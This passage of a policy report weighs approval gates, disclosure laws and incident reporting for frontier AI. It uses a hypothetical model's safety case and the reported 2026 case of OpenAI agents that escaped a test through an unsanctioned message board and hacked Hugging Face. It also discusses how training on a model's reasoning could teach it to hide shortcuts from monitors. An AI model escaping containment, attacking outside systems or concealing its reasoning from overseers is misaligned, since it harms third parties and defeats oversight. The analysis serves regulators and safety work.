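A safety case lets others look for weak steps in the developer's reasoning. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants. They extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Heron and wants to sell access to it through its own servers. The biological weapons part of its safety case might look like this.

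| Part | What the developer writes | Where a reviewer would attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Selling access to Heron will not materially help a person without expert training to make a dangerous virus | "Materially" has no number; the claim leaves out experts, stolen copies and the developer's own staff |
| Argument | Heron adds little to what people can already do, filters stop most dangerous requests, and staff catch the rest | The filters and the staff may fail together |
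| Evidence on ability | With filters off, 14 of 100 biology graduates completed a harmless stand-in task using Heron, against 10 of 100 without it | The trial is too small to rule out a large effect |
| Evidence on filters | The filters blocked 99% of known attacks; testers spent 800 hours without finding a general way round them | Outsiders will spend far longer |
| Evidence on monitoring | In a drill, staff caught 45 of 50 planted attempts and closed each account within an hour | Colleagues wrote the planted attempts; an hour is long enough to copy instructions |
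| Remaining doubt | Heron may have recognised some of the tests, and testers worked in only five languages | The developer does not say what finding would change its mind |

The reviewer would probably begin with the trial. It is too small to show that Heron gives no meaningful help, though the developer will be tempted to write that. The difference of four percentage points between the groups is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence range runs from about −5 to +13 points, and at the top of that range Heron would raise the success rate from 10% to 23%. A trial with about 200 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

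The 800 hours of attacks are also weaker evidence than they seem. By the rule of three, testers who find nothing in 800 hours can conclude only that a successful attack probably takes more than 267 hours of effort on average. If 1,000 outsiders each try for ten hours, they could still find as many as 37 successful attacks, and if one of them posts a method online, the rest can use it.

The filters miss 1% of attacks and the staff miss 10%, so the developer may multiply the two rates and conclude that one attack in 1,000 gets past both. That is correct only if the two fail independently. If staff look only at conversations the filters have flagged, they will never see the attacks the filters missed, and one in 100 gets through.

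The reviewer could still reasonably allow Heron to be sold to businesses whose identity the developer has verified, while the developer runs a larger trial and builds a second monitor that works by a different method.

Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors and officials had recently completed a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that they had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, looked for reasons to confirm this, and misjudged the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft. An AI company that has already announced a launch date will also be tempted to look for confirmation that its system is safe, so the person who accepts the safety case should not work for the person who wrote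 it.

### Drug approval and the burden of proof

The most important rule in any approval system may be the one that determines what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under a 1938 law, an American drug company had to submit evidence of safety, but its application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete. Each time, the company had to resubmit it and the 60 days started again. She was still asking for data when doctors in Europe and Australia linked the drug to birth defects.

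Congress changed the default in 1962, so a drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it. The company must supply evidence that the drug is safe and "substantial evidence" from controlled trials that it works.

The default is different at the start of human testing. A company that wants to give people a new drug for the first time files its plan with the FDA and may begin after 30 days unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The agency can also impose a hold later if a trial reveals a danger. The rule can be lighter at this stage because the first trial exposes only a few dozen people, under close medical supervision. The company must still prove that the drug is safe and effective before selling it to the public.

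A developer could expand access to an AI model in the same way. Suppose it first admits 1,000 customers, who each make 20 requests a day for 30 days. If none of those 600,000 requests produces a dangerous answer, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 200,000. Another 30 days with 100,000 customers and no dangerous answers would lower it to one in 20 million. Each stage then provides the evidence for the next, as long as the developer can detect failures. Releasing in stages protects less against deliberate misuse, because a single hostile customer in the first group may be enough to cause harm.

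The FDA can withdraw its approval too, but the company is entitled to contest the decision, which can take years. In 2011 the agency approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on early evidence. A larger trial in 2019 found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing approval in 2020 and did so in 2023. The US health secretary can act faster against an "imminent hazard", and used this power in 1977 to suspend the diabetes drug phenformin. Aviation regulators move faster still. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash and kept it on the ground for 20 months.

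An AI law would need to allow emergency orders that take effect at once, with a proper hearing soon afterwards. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can cut customers off within minutes, but it should rehearse this because some customers may be hospitals. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak safeguards for such "irreversible release" among the gaps in British policy. A regulator should demand much stronger evidence before giving an approval it can't withdraw.

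### Approving changes in advance

AI-based medical software poses a problem for the FDA that drugs do not, because manufacturers want to retrain it often and a fresh review of every version would be slow. In December 2022 Congress addressed this by writing the predetermined change control plan into law. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks and benefits it expects. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without further review. A change that falls outside the plan or fails its tests may still require a new submission.

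The plan for a program that flags possible bleeding on brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. The new version would still have to catch at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of scans kept out of the training data. The manufacturer could not use the plan to make the program diagnose tumours, because that would be a new intended use.

A general-purpose model has no such boundary, and further training can give it abilities nobody intended. Its test results are also harder to interpret. A panel of radiologists can usually settle whether a scan shows a bleed, but testers cannot use a fixed set of prompts to establish whether a model would help a determined attacker.

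A regulator could still let a developer tighten a filter, connect the model to tools on an agreed list, or add training up to, say, 5% of the original computation. In return, the developer would repeat every dangerous-capability test with the original elicitation budget and compare the results with those of the version the regulator approved, so that small changes could not add up unnoticed. The permission would end if the model crossed a capability threshold or the developer removed a safeguard. This arrangement would work for updates to an approved model, but not for a new generation of models.

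It would also close a gap in California's law, which lets the developer decide which modifications are substantial. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give a similar job to a Commerce Department official. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists "modification criteria" among the rules that this official would have to write.

### Before training, before internal use, before release

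In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the attack in a September letter to the AI minister and asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Requiring approval before public release would not have prevented the attack, because it happened during testing. Governor Gavin Newsom referred to other agents that had hacked companies, in some cases "undetected for months" (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026).

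A decision at release also comes too late to prevent some other harms. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and the developer can use it to work on its successor. By release, the company has also spent its money and may have promised the product to investors, so stopping is hardest then. There are two earlier points at which to decide.

Nobody can test a model before it is trained. But before a large training run, the developer can use results from earlier and smaller models, along with a forecast, to ask whether its security and containment would be adequate for the most capable model the run might plausibly produce. A company can stop at this point, as Anthropic has shown. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure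 the weights and improve alignment. Amodei, its CEO, called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a narrower lead or less patient shareholders might have skipped the delay.

The next decision is whether to deploy the model internally, giving it access to the company's code, servers and research. Testers can now examine the model in isolation. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. An outside evaluator could not finish a full assessment in that time, because the European Code of Practice recommends 20 business days for one. In his outline for legislation, Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days for a much stronger model, which would be long enough.

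The third decision is public release, where the developer would present a case like Heron's. The three decisions can follow different procedures. The FDA's 30-day rule would suit training and internal use. The developer would give notice, show that its containment works, and go ahead unless the regulator orders a hold. Wide release would need explicit approval.

### What lawmakers and companies proposed in 2026

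None of the proposals below is law. In California, Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required a "kill switch" for shutting models down in an emergency (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). But in September 2026, after the hacking incidents, he ordered officials to study the idea, along with placing independent verifiers inside the companies.

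The officials' recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards itself, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The legislature would have to pass these measures, and Newsom's term ends in January.

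On the same day, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on Britain. The committee identified ten gaps in the country's AI rules, including no power to halt deployment, no controls on training and internal use, and no duty to produce safety evidence before release. Its recommendations include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The committee wants ministers, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, but the government does not have to follow its advice.

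Amodei's plan for American legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), an earlier Anthropic draft bill, leaked to Politico, would let the government block a model only if it threatened harm above the state laws' figures of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Those figures make more sense for triggering reports than for blocking models, since a regulator bound by them could not act to prevent smaller disasters.

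Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House on 23 July. The bill relies mainly on disclosure and auditing, and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers would publish frameworks, including how they decide on deployment, and the very largest would have to retain licensed verifiers. The sponsors' summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) mentions audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, but not approval before release. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containment, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

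| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Checks before a decision | Power to stop a model | Reach before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | Need legislation | State standards and independent testing | Emergency shutdown; cap on self-improvement | Training and development |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee report | Advice to the British government | Safety evidence before release | Names its absence as a gap | Training and internal use |
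| Amodei's plan | A company chief's outline | Risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators | Government could block risky training | Training and use in AI research |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Published frameworks; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | None among the duties in the sponsors' summary | Amendment on containment sought |

Section 164 of the Massachusetts Senate's economic development bill (S.3228) and Australia's planned law on AI standards are also still proposals.

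The American plans conflict over who should have final authority. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards to replace differing state rules, which could prevent California from using its own shutdown power. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states may exceed. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it passes before the present Congress ends on 3 January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects legislation to have better prospects once Democrats control both houses, but thinks the White House may be unreceptive.

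### The case against a gate

Britain's government has decided against mandatory testing. In September its AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the Commons business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. His main reason was that the United States and China dominate frontier development, so a British law could achieve little (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He also warned that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it passed such a law (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). He prefers to leave oversight to each sector's regulators (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026).

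Reynolds is right that Britain cannot stop a training run in California, and a British sales ban would not prevent an attack by an escaped agent. His fear about access also has some basis, since Meta withheld a new family of models from the EU in 2024, citing its unpredictable regulation. But the other leading American developers sell there under the AI Act. A company would give up Britain more readily than the EU, which has more than six times the population, so a test unique to Britain would risk losing access to models. A British law that accepted the evidence developers already prepare for the EU would add little to their costs and give them little reason to leave.

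David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company is shaping the rules to suit itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also notes the plan's chilly reception outside Anthropic. The usual worry, that established companies can afford compliance and newcomers cannot, is not very convincing at this scale, because a company able to train a frontier model can pay a few million dollars for tests. Capture is more likely to come from Congress turning Anthropic's current practices into law. Anthropic would then have nothing to change while its rivals caught up, and the law would not cover any danger Anthropic had overlooked. The remedy is for a public body to write the standard, as California's officials recommend.

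When approval is delayed, patients die waiting for drugs that work. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that American companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the 1962 law and only about 16 a year after it. Critics replied that many of the missing drugs would have been useless and that new drugs had become scarcer in other countries too. Even so, regulation probably caused part of the fall. An understaffed AI regulator could also delay useful models, which lose their commercial value much faster than drugs do. A deadline would help, but approving models automatically when it passed would repeat the weakness of the 1938 law. It would be better to let the regulator extend the deadline only by naming the missing evidence, much as Kelsey did.

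The objection that the tests are immature is harder to answer. Suppose five models in 100 are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. It would flag four of the five dangerous models and 19 of the 95 safe ones. More than four-fifths of the models it stopped would be safe, and one dangerous model would go on sale with official approval. Because of this problem, some people want developers to begin with disclosure and leave approval until later.

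The developer, though, has to make the same decision with the same poor tests, and has more to gain from a favourable reading. Even so, blocking the models that fail would cut the share of dangerous models among those released from 5% to 1.3%. But the error rate is too high to treat a failed test as final. A flagged model should get a short hold and a second, deeper examination by different testers, with limited release to vetted customers in the meantime if the suspected danger allows it. A second test with the same error rate would, if its errors were independent of the first test's, clear about 15 of the 19 flagged safe models and let through about one of the four dangerous ones.

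## Requiring developers to publish what they know about risks

Many people who oppose letting regulators block AI models still support requiring developers to publish what they know about the risks. California, New York and Illinois have all adopted this approach. Publication does not stop a release, but it gives customers, researchers and legislators information they can act on, and it costs far less than an approval system.

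### The case for starting with disclosure

Bommasani and colleagues make the fullest official argument for disclosure in their 2025 report for California's governor, which shaped SB 53. They argue that regulators know too little about frontier models to write good detailed rules, and that developers hold most of the missing evidence. Early rules also tend to last because companies and agencies organise themselves around them, so a mistake made now could persist for decades. Requiring disclosure is a safer first step because the evidence will be useful whatever form later rules take.

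The public lacked much of this information when the report was written. The report cites a 2024 index in which major developers earned, on average, 47% of the available points for openness about their models' risks, 31% for how they reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models in use. Governments need such information to write rules, decide which systems to buy and choose where to send their few inspectors. The report often favours publication over private reports to agencies, because journalists, academics and citizens are frequently the first to notice a harm.

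Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* describes SB 53 as its sponsor's attempt to pursue similar goals without directly regulating how companies operate.

In November 2026, after a year of experience with the law, Singer and colleagues defended the same approach in *Trust but Verify*. They acknowledge that some dangers that were hypothetical in 2025 are now well documented, including models that exploit unknown software flaws and get into outside databases. They call SB 53 a first step and want the state to get better at checking what companies tell it. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the state office that receives developers' reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

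Brundage and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public transparency alone cannot support trust, because developers have good reasons to keep many of the important details confidential and only experts can interpret them. The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) also calls "mere transparency" insufficient. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment.

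Bommasani and colleagues concede the main point, describing transparency as a means to accountability that often falls short unless someone can verify the disclosures. The two sides disagree mostly about when to move to stronger rules. SB 53 requires the state to review the law's definitions every year, but it does not require anyone to report on whether disclosure is still enough. New York and Illinois do somewhat better because the agencies in charge must include any recommended changes in regular reports to legislators.

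### What the laws make public

California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights and manages the risks of internal use. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

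Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model, with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. Many developers already publish a long technical document called a system card with each model, and this satisfies the law if it contains the required information. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

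The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" each one. The Illinois General Assembly requires machine-readable risk summaries, which would make it easier for researchers to compare companies. It also requires developers to publish a redacted copy of each yearly audit report.

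European rules require less disclosure to the public but more to the regulator. The AI Act requires every provider to publish a summary of its training data, but this reveals little about a model's dangers. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They don't have to publish either summary for models that qualify as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. However, the AI Office receives the complete, unredacted framework within five business days of the framework's confirmation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

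| Law | Public | Authority only | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework; transparency report with risk summaries | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, in stages from 2027 | The same as California, plus a redacted audit report | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
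| EU | Training-data summary; summaries of framework and model report where necessary | Full framework and model report; incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The source for the Illinois penalties is a summary by Carahsoft, a technology distributor, and the source for the European penalties is *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

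All three states let a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, but it does not have to give that text to the state. In Illinois the auditor can see unredacted material, but the attorney general receives the redacted audit report (DLA Piper, 2026). Unless the attorney general investigates, no official has to check whether a redaction was justified.

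The states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Large developers are also forbidden to misrepresent how well they follow their own frameworks. In California and New York, the penalties for these violations apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but would not face a fine under it.

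The American fines are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would lose $50 million in sales by admitting that its model failed a test. A single $1 million fine would not make honesty more profitable than lying, even if the state were certain to catch the lie. The maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, so a 4% chance of paying it would outweigh the gain from lying. A company caught lying might also face several penalties at once, or lawsuits from its investors, but the state fines add little to those deterrents.

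### What only the state sees

Transparency reports do not cover models that a developer uses only internally. For those models, developers send the states confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule in California, but needs the state's agreement to do so in New York or Illinois.

These internal-use summaries are exempt from public records laws. California must publish a yearly report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined, but the report does not have to cover the summaries. A company could therefore use a dangerous model in its own research for a year without the public learning that it exists.

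Some secrecy is justified. A public notice that an unreleased model can break into most computer systems would tell thieves what to steal. But such a notice becomes less dangerous once the developer has secured or released the model. A law could require publication after a fixed delay, perhaps six months, and let the regulator extend the delay if the developer shows that publication would still be dangerous.

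### One risk described in two ways

The imagined model Heron, whose biological risks the earlier safety case covered, might also be able to carry out cyberattacks. Its developer could publish this:

"We tested Heron's cyber capabilities extensively with internal and external experts. Although Heron improves on earlier models, we believe our safeguards keep the risk low. We will continue to monitor the situation."

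It would be hard to prove any of this false. A checkable entry would look more like the following.

| Item | What the developer publishes | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Heron 2.1, tested in March and sold since April without further training | Whether the company tested the model it sells |
| Danger | Breaking into a defended company network without human help | Whether the test resembles the danger |
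| Limit | A success rate of 20%, set in the framework published in January | Whether the company moved the limit after seeing the result |
| Result | With filters off, 9 successes in 100 attempts, each on a different network | How much of the result could be luck |
| Effort | 400 hours of expert work and $200 of computation per attempt; half that computation gave 5 successes | Whether a richer attacker would do better |
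| Safeguards | Filters stopped 970 of 1,000 harmful requests written by outsiders | How much gets through |
| Outside test | A named firm had 20 business days and recorded 13 successes in 100 attempts | Whether the firm agrees |
| Omissions | Network designs and attack methods, withheld for security; the regulator has the full text | Whether the omissions could hide a bad result |
| Commitment | The company will withdraw Heron's hacking tools if any later test exceeds the limit | Whether it keeps its word |

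This entry is less reassuring. The developer's own result has a 95% confidence range of about 4% to 16%, which is below the limit. The outside firm's range is about 7% to 21%, which extends above the limit, and the success rate was still rising when the computing budget ran out. The developer could have written the vague paragraph about these same results.

A good rule would require all nine items for every major risk. SB 53 requires a summary of the results and of outsiders' involvement, but it does not mention the number of attempts, the elicitation effort or a limit set in advance. New York's new office can consider further publication requirements, so it may be able to require a form like this one without new legislation. SB 53 gives no California agency comparable power.

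### What happened when medicine required results

A law Congress passed in 2007 requires sponsors of many trials of drugs and medical devices to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of collecting the main data. Sponsors fill in standard tables on the participants, the outcomes and the side effects. Those that miss the deadline risk fines of $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation.

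At first, few trial sponsors complied. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) found that about 13% of the trials probably covered by the law had reported results within a year. The government clarified the rules in 2017. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) then examined 4,209 trials with results due and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Companies did better than universities, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few, which suggests that some sponsors failed to report because they lacked staff and routines.

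The two studies did not cover exactly the same trials, but the clearer rules probably helped. Enforcement was very weak. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021, more than three years after the first deadlines under the new rules. It sent only a few more over the next two years and fined nobody. This was a missed opportunity, because most sponsors that received even a preliminary warning letter soon posted their results.

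Only a small number of companies train frontier models, so an AI regulator could check for the required documents on the day of each release. Outright failures to publish should therefore be rarer than in medicine, and the quality of the documents is likely to be the bigger problem. Still, DeVito and colleagues could count the missing trial results only because a public register listed every trial and its dates. An AI regulator should keep a similar list of covered models and the documents due for each.

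### How much AI developers publish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, five months after SB 53 took effect. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI received a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D−.

These grades are only a rough measure of openness about risk. Seven experts assigned them at their own discretion, and the category includes whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

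The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, while the three Chinese companies had not published any. This is some evidence that legal duties work, although companies also had other reasons to publish. The reviewers found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority over decisions.

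*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) updates the index that Bommasani and colleagues cited. It scores companies out of 100 on specific disclosures about training data, computation, risks and use. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers also changed the questions and added companies, so the fall does not prove that the same companies became much more secretive. xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14, while IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business. The index appeared in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it is a useful baseline for judging the law.

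### A training error that could stay private

Frontier models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misconduct. Suppose Heron's developer penalises the model during training for taking shortcuts, and accidentally also applies the penalty to its written reasoning. The model might then mention shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them. This would make the shortcuts harder to detect and the monitoring figures look better.

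If the developer published an account of the error, other companies could check their own training for the same mistake. They could not do so if the developer said only that it "monitors model reasoning."

No current law would clearly require the developer to publish such an account. SB 53 requires summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, but the developer could leave out a training error unless its framework made the error part of an assessment. The error probably would not count as a critical safety incident either, because the model would have to deceive its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Even if it did count, the incident report would be confidential. Under the European Code, the AI Office might learn of the error from the full model report or by asking for records, but the public summary needs only high-level descriptions.

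If a developer told the public that it could catch dangerous plans by reading a model's reasoning, and then learned that an error had made this unreliable, repeating the claim could violate the ban on misleading statements. But the developer could comply by saying less. A better rule would require developers to publish any discovery that a safeguard named in their framework is materially weaker than they had believed, once they have fixed the weakness or a set period has passed.

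### Trade secrets, attackers and empty compliance

Companies reasonably fear that disclosure will help their competitors, but a competitor learns little of commercial value from Heron's 13 successes in 100 attempts. Training methods and data are much more sensitive, and a report on test results can usually omit them. More seriously, the state laws let companies decide on their own redactions. When the European Medicines Agency began publishing drug companies' clinical reports in 2016, it let companies propose redactions but made the final decision itself. In the first year, only about 0.01% of some 1.3 million pages had redactions for commercial confidentiality. AI reports may need more redactions, but an official should still review them.

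Disclosure can also help attackers, so a report should leave out wording that defeats a filter and instructions for any attack that still works. Security researchers tell the software maker about a flaw first and publish later, often after 90 days, to give the maker time to fix it. The same practice would suit most weaknesses in AI safeguards. Some published results would still draw attackers to a capable model, though attackers could also learn of its capabilities from the developer's advertising.

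Empty compliance is harder to prevent. Because the state laws punish a company for breaking its own framework, they give it a reason to promise very little. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger limit. Some said their decisions depended on what competitors did, so the laws may have played no part. But lawmakers should expect weaker promises under any rule that enforces only what a company chooses to promise. A required minimum, such as the nine items in Heron's entry, would stop a company from complying by saying almost nothing.

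### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their own services, if the requirement reasonably serves a public interest and is not too burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this lenient test to a California law that made pregnancy centres post notices mentioning abortion. If a court finds that a law compels opinions on a controversial subject, it may apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass.

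The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against California twice in 2024 on constitutional grounds. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it found that the state probably could not make online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. Those assessments would have gone to the attorney general in confidence, so keeping reports private does not remove the constitutional problem. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

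More recent decisions have been mixed. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report pricing information. Later that year, while an appeal was pending, it blocked a California law requiring large companies to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change, but let a companion law on measuring and reporting emissions go ahead. In March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to block the state's law on disclosing AI training data, which xAI had challenged as compelled speech and a taking of its trade secrets.

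SB 53 has elements of both kinds of law. A release date or a count of successful attacks is a fact about the company's own product, and the state has a strong interest in preventing mass deaths. But a developer could argue that an assessment of "catastrophic risk" is an opinion on a subject on which experts disagree. California could reply that SB 53, unlike the law in *X Corp.*, concerns product safety, and that each developer sets its own thresholds and reaches its own conclusions.

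Courts are more likely to uphold a rule that requires a company to report the version tested, the number of attempts and the number of successes than one that requires it to discuss the dangers of AI in general. Those details are also more useful to readers, who can check them. If a court strikes down one of SB 53's duties, the law's severability clause is meant to keep the others in force.

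## Defining which failures must be reported, and how fast

A transparency report covers what a developer knew when it released a model. Governments also need to hear about failures during testing or after release early enough to warn others. California said its reporting law did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, the best-known AI accident of the year.

### The choices a drafter faces

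*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes seven choices that the designer of any such system has to make.

| Choice | Options | SB 53's rule for developers |
|---|---|---|
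| Purpose | Learning from failures, or holding companies to account | Both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users or victims; a regulator or another body | Developers must report to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security |
| How far the danger went | A flaw; a flaw exposed to the outside world; a near miss; actual harm | Actual harm, except in some cases of deception by a model |
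| Compulsion | Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory for frontier models, voluntary for others |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or enforcement | Review, possible sharing within government, and a yearly summary without names |

The two purposes conflict, because a company that expects a fine for a mistake has a reason to keep quiet about it. Wei and Heim found that systems serving both purposes are rare. Aviation avoids the conflict by keeping its compulsory and voluntary schemes separate.

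Developers know the most about their own tests, but customers and victims notice other failures first, and they seldom report them to the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product reported it to the shop or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% and to a government agency only 10%. An AI law should therefore require companies that build products on a model to pass serious complaints to the model's developer. California accepts reports from the public, but its Office of Emergency Services has to review only those from developers.

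Several governments may also want the same report. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. The US Coast Guard runs a simpler system for pollution and railway accidents, in which its National Response Center takes one report and passes it to every agency that needs it.

### Where aviation and medicine draw the line

Aviation regulators list the events that must be reported. An American aircraft operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident and after certain incidents that harmed nobody, such as a flight-control failure, a fire in flight, or a crew member becoming too ill to work. A manufacturer must generally tell the FAA within 24 hours of determining that a defect in its product has caused a listed failure.

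In the European Union, pilots, engineers and other staff have 72 hours to report a listed occurrence. An airline or manufacturer has 72 hours from learning of it to inform the authority. If the company finds a safety risk when it analyses the occurrence, it must send preliminary results within 30 days and, normally, final results within three months.

Lists of reportable failures are quick to apply because an airline does not need to judge how close a fire came to killing someone before reporting it. But a list covers only what its writers foresaw, so American airlines must also report any other defect that they think may endanger an aircraft.

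For medical devices, the FDA relies more on a judgement about what would happen if the failure recurred. A manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that harmed nobody if a recurrence would be likely to contribute to a death or serious injury. If an infusion pump stops delivering a drug and a nurse notices before the patient is harmed, the manufacturer still has to report the failure because the next patient could be seriously harmed. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer needs to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

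An AI law could use both methods. It could list failures that developers have already seen, such as a model getting out of its test environment or using an outsider's system without permission, and apply the FDA's test to everything else. The test would need one change, because a faulty pump will do the same job next time but an AI agent may have a different task and different tools. The developer should have to consider what the same behaviour could do anywhere people are likely to use the model.

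### What the AI laws require

| Law | What triggers a report | First report due | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
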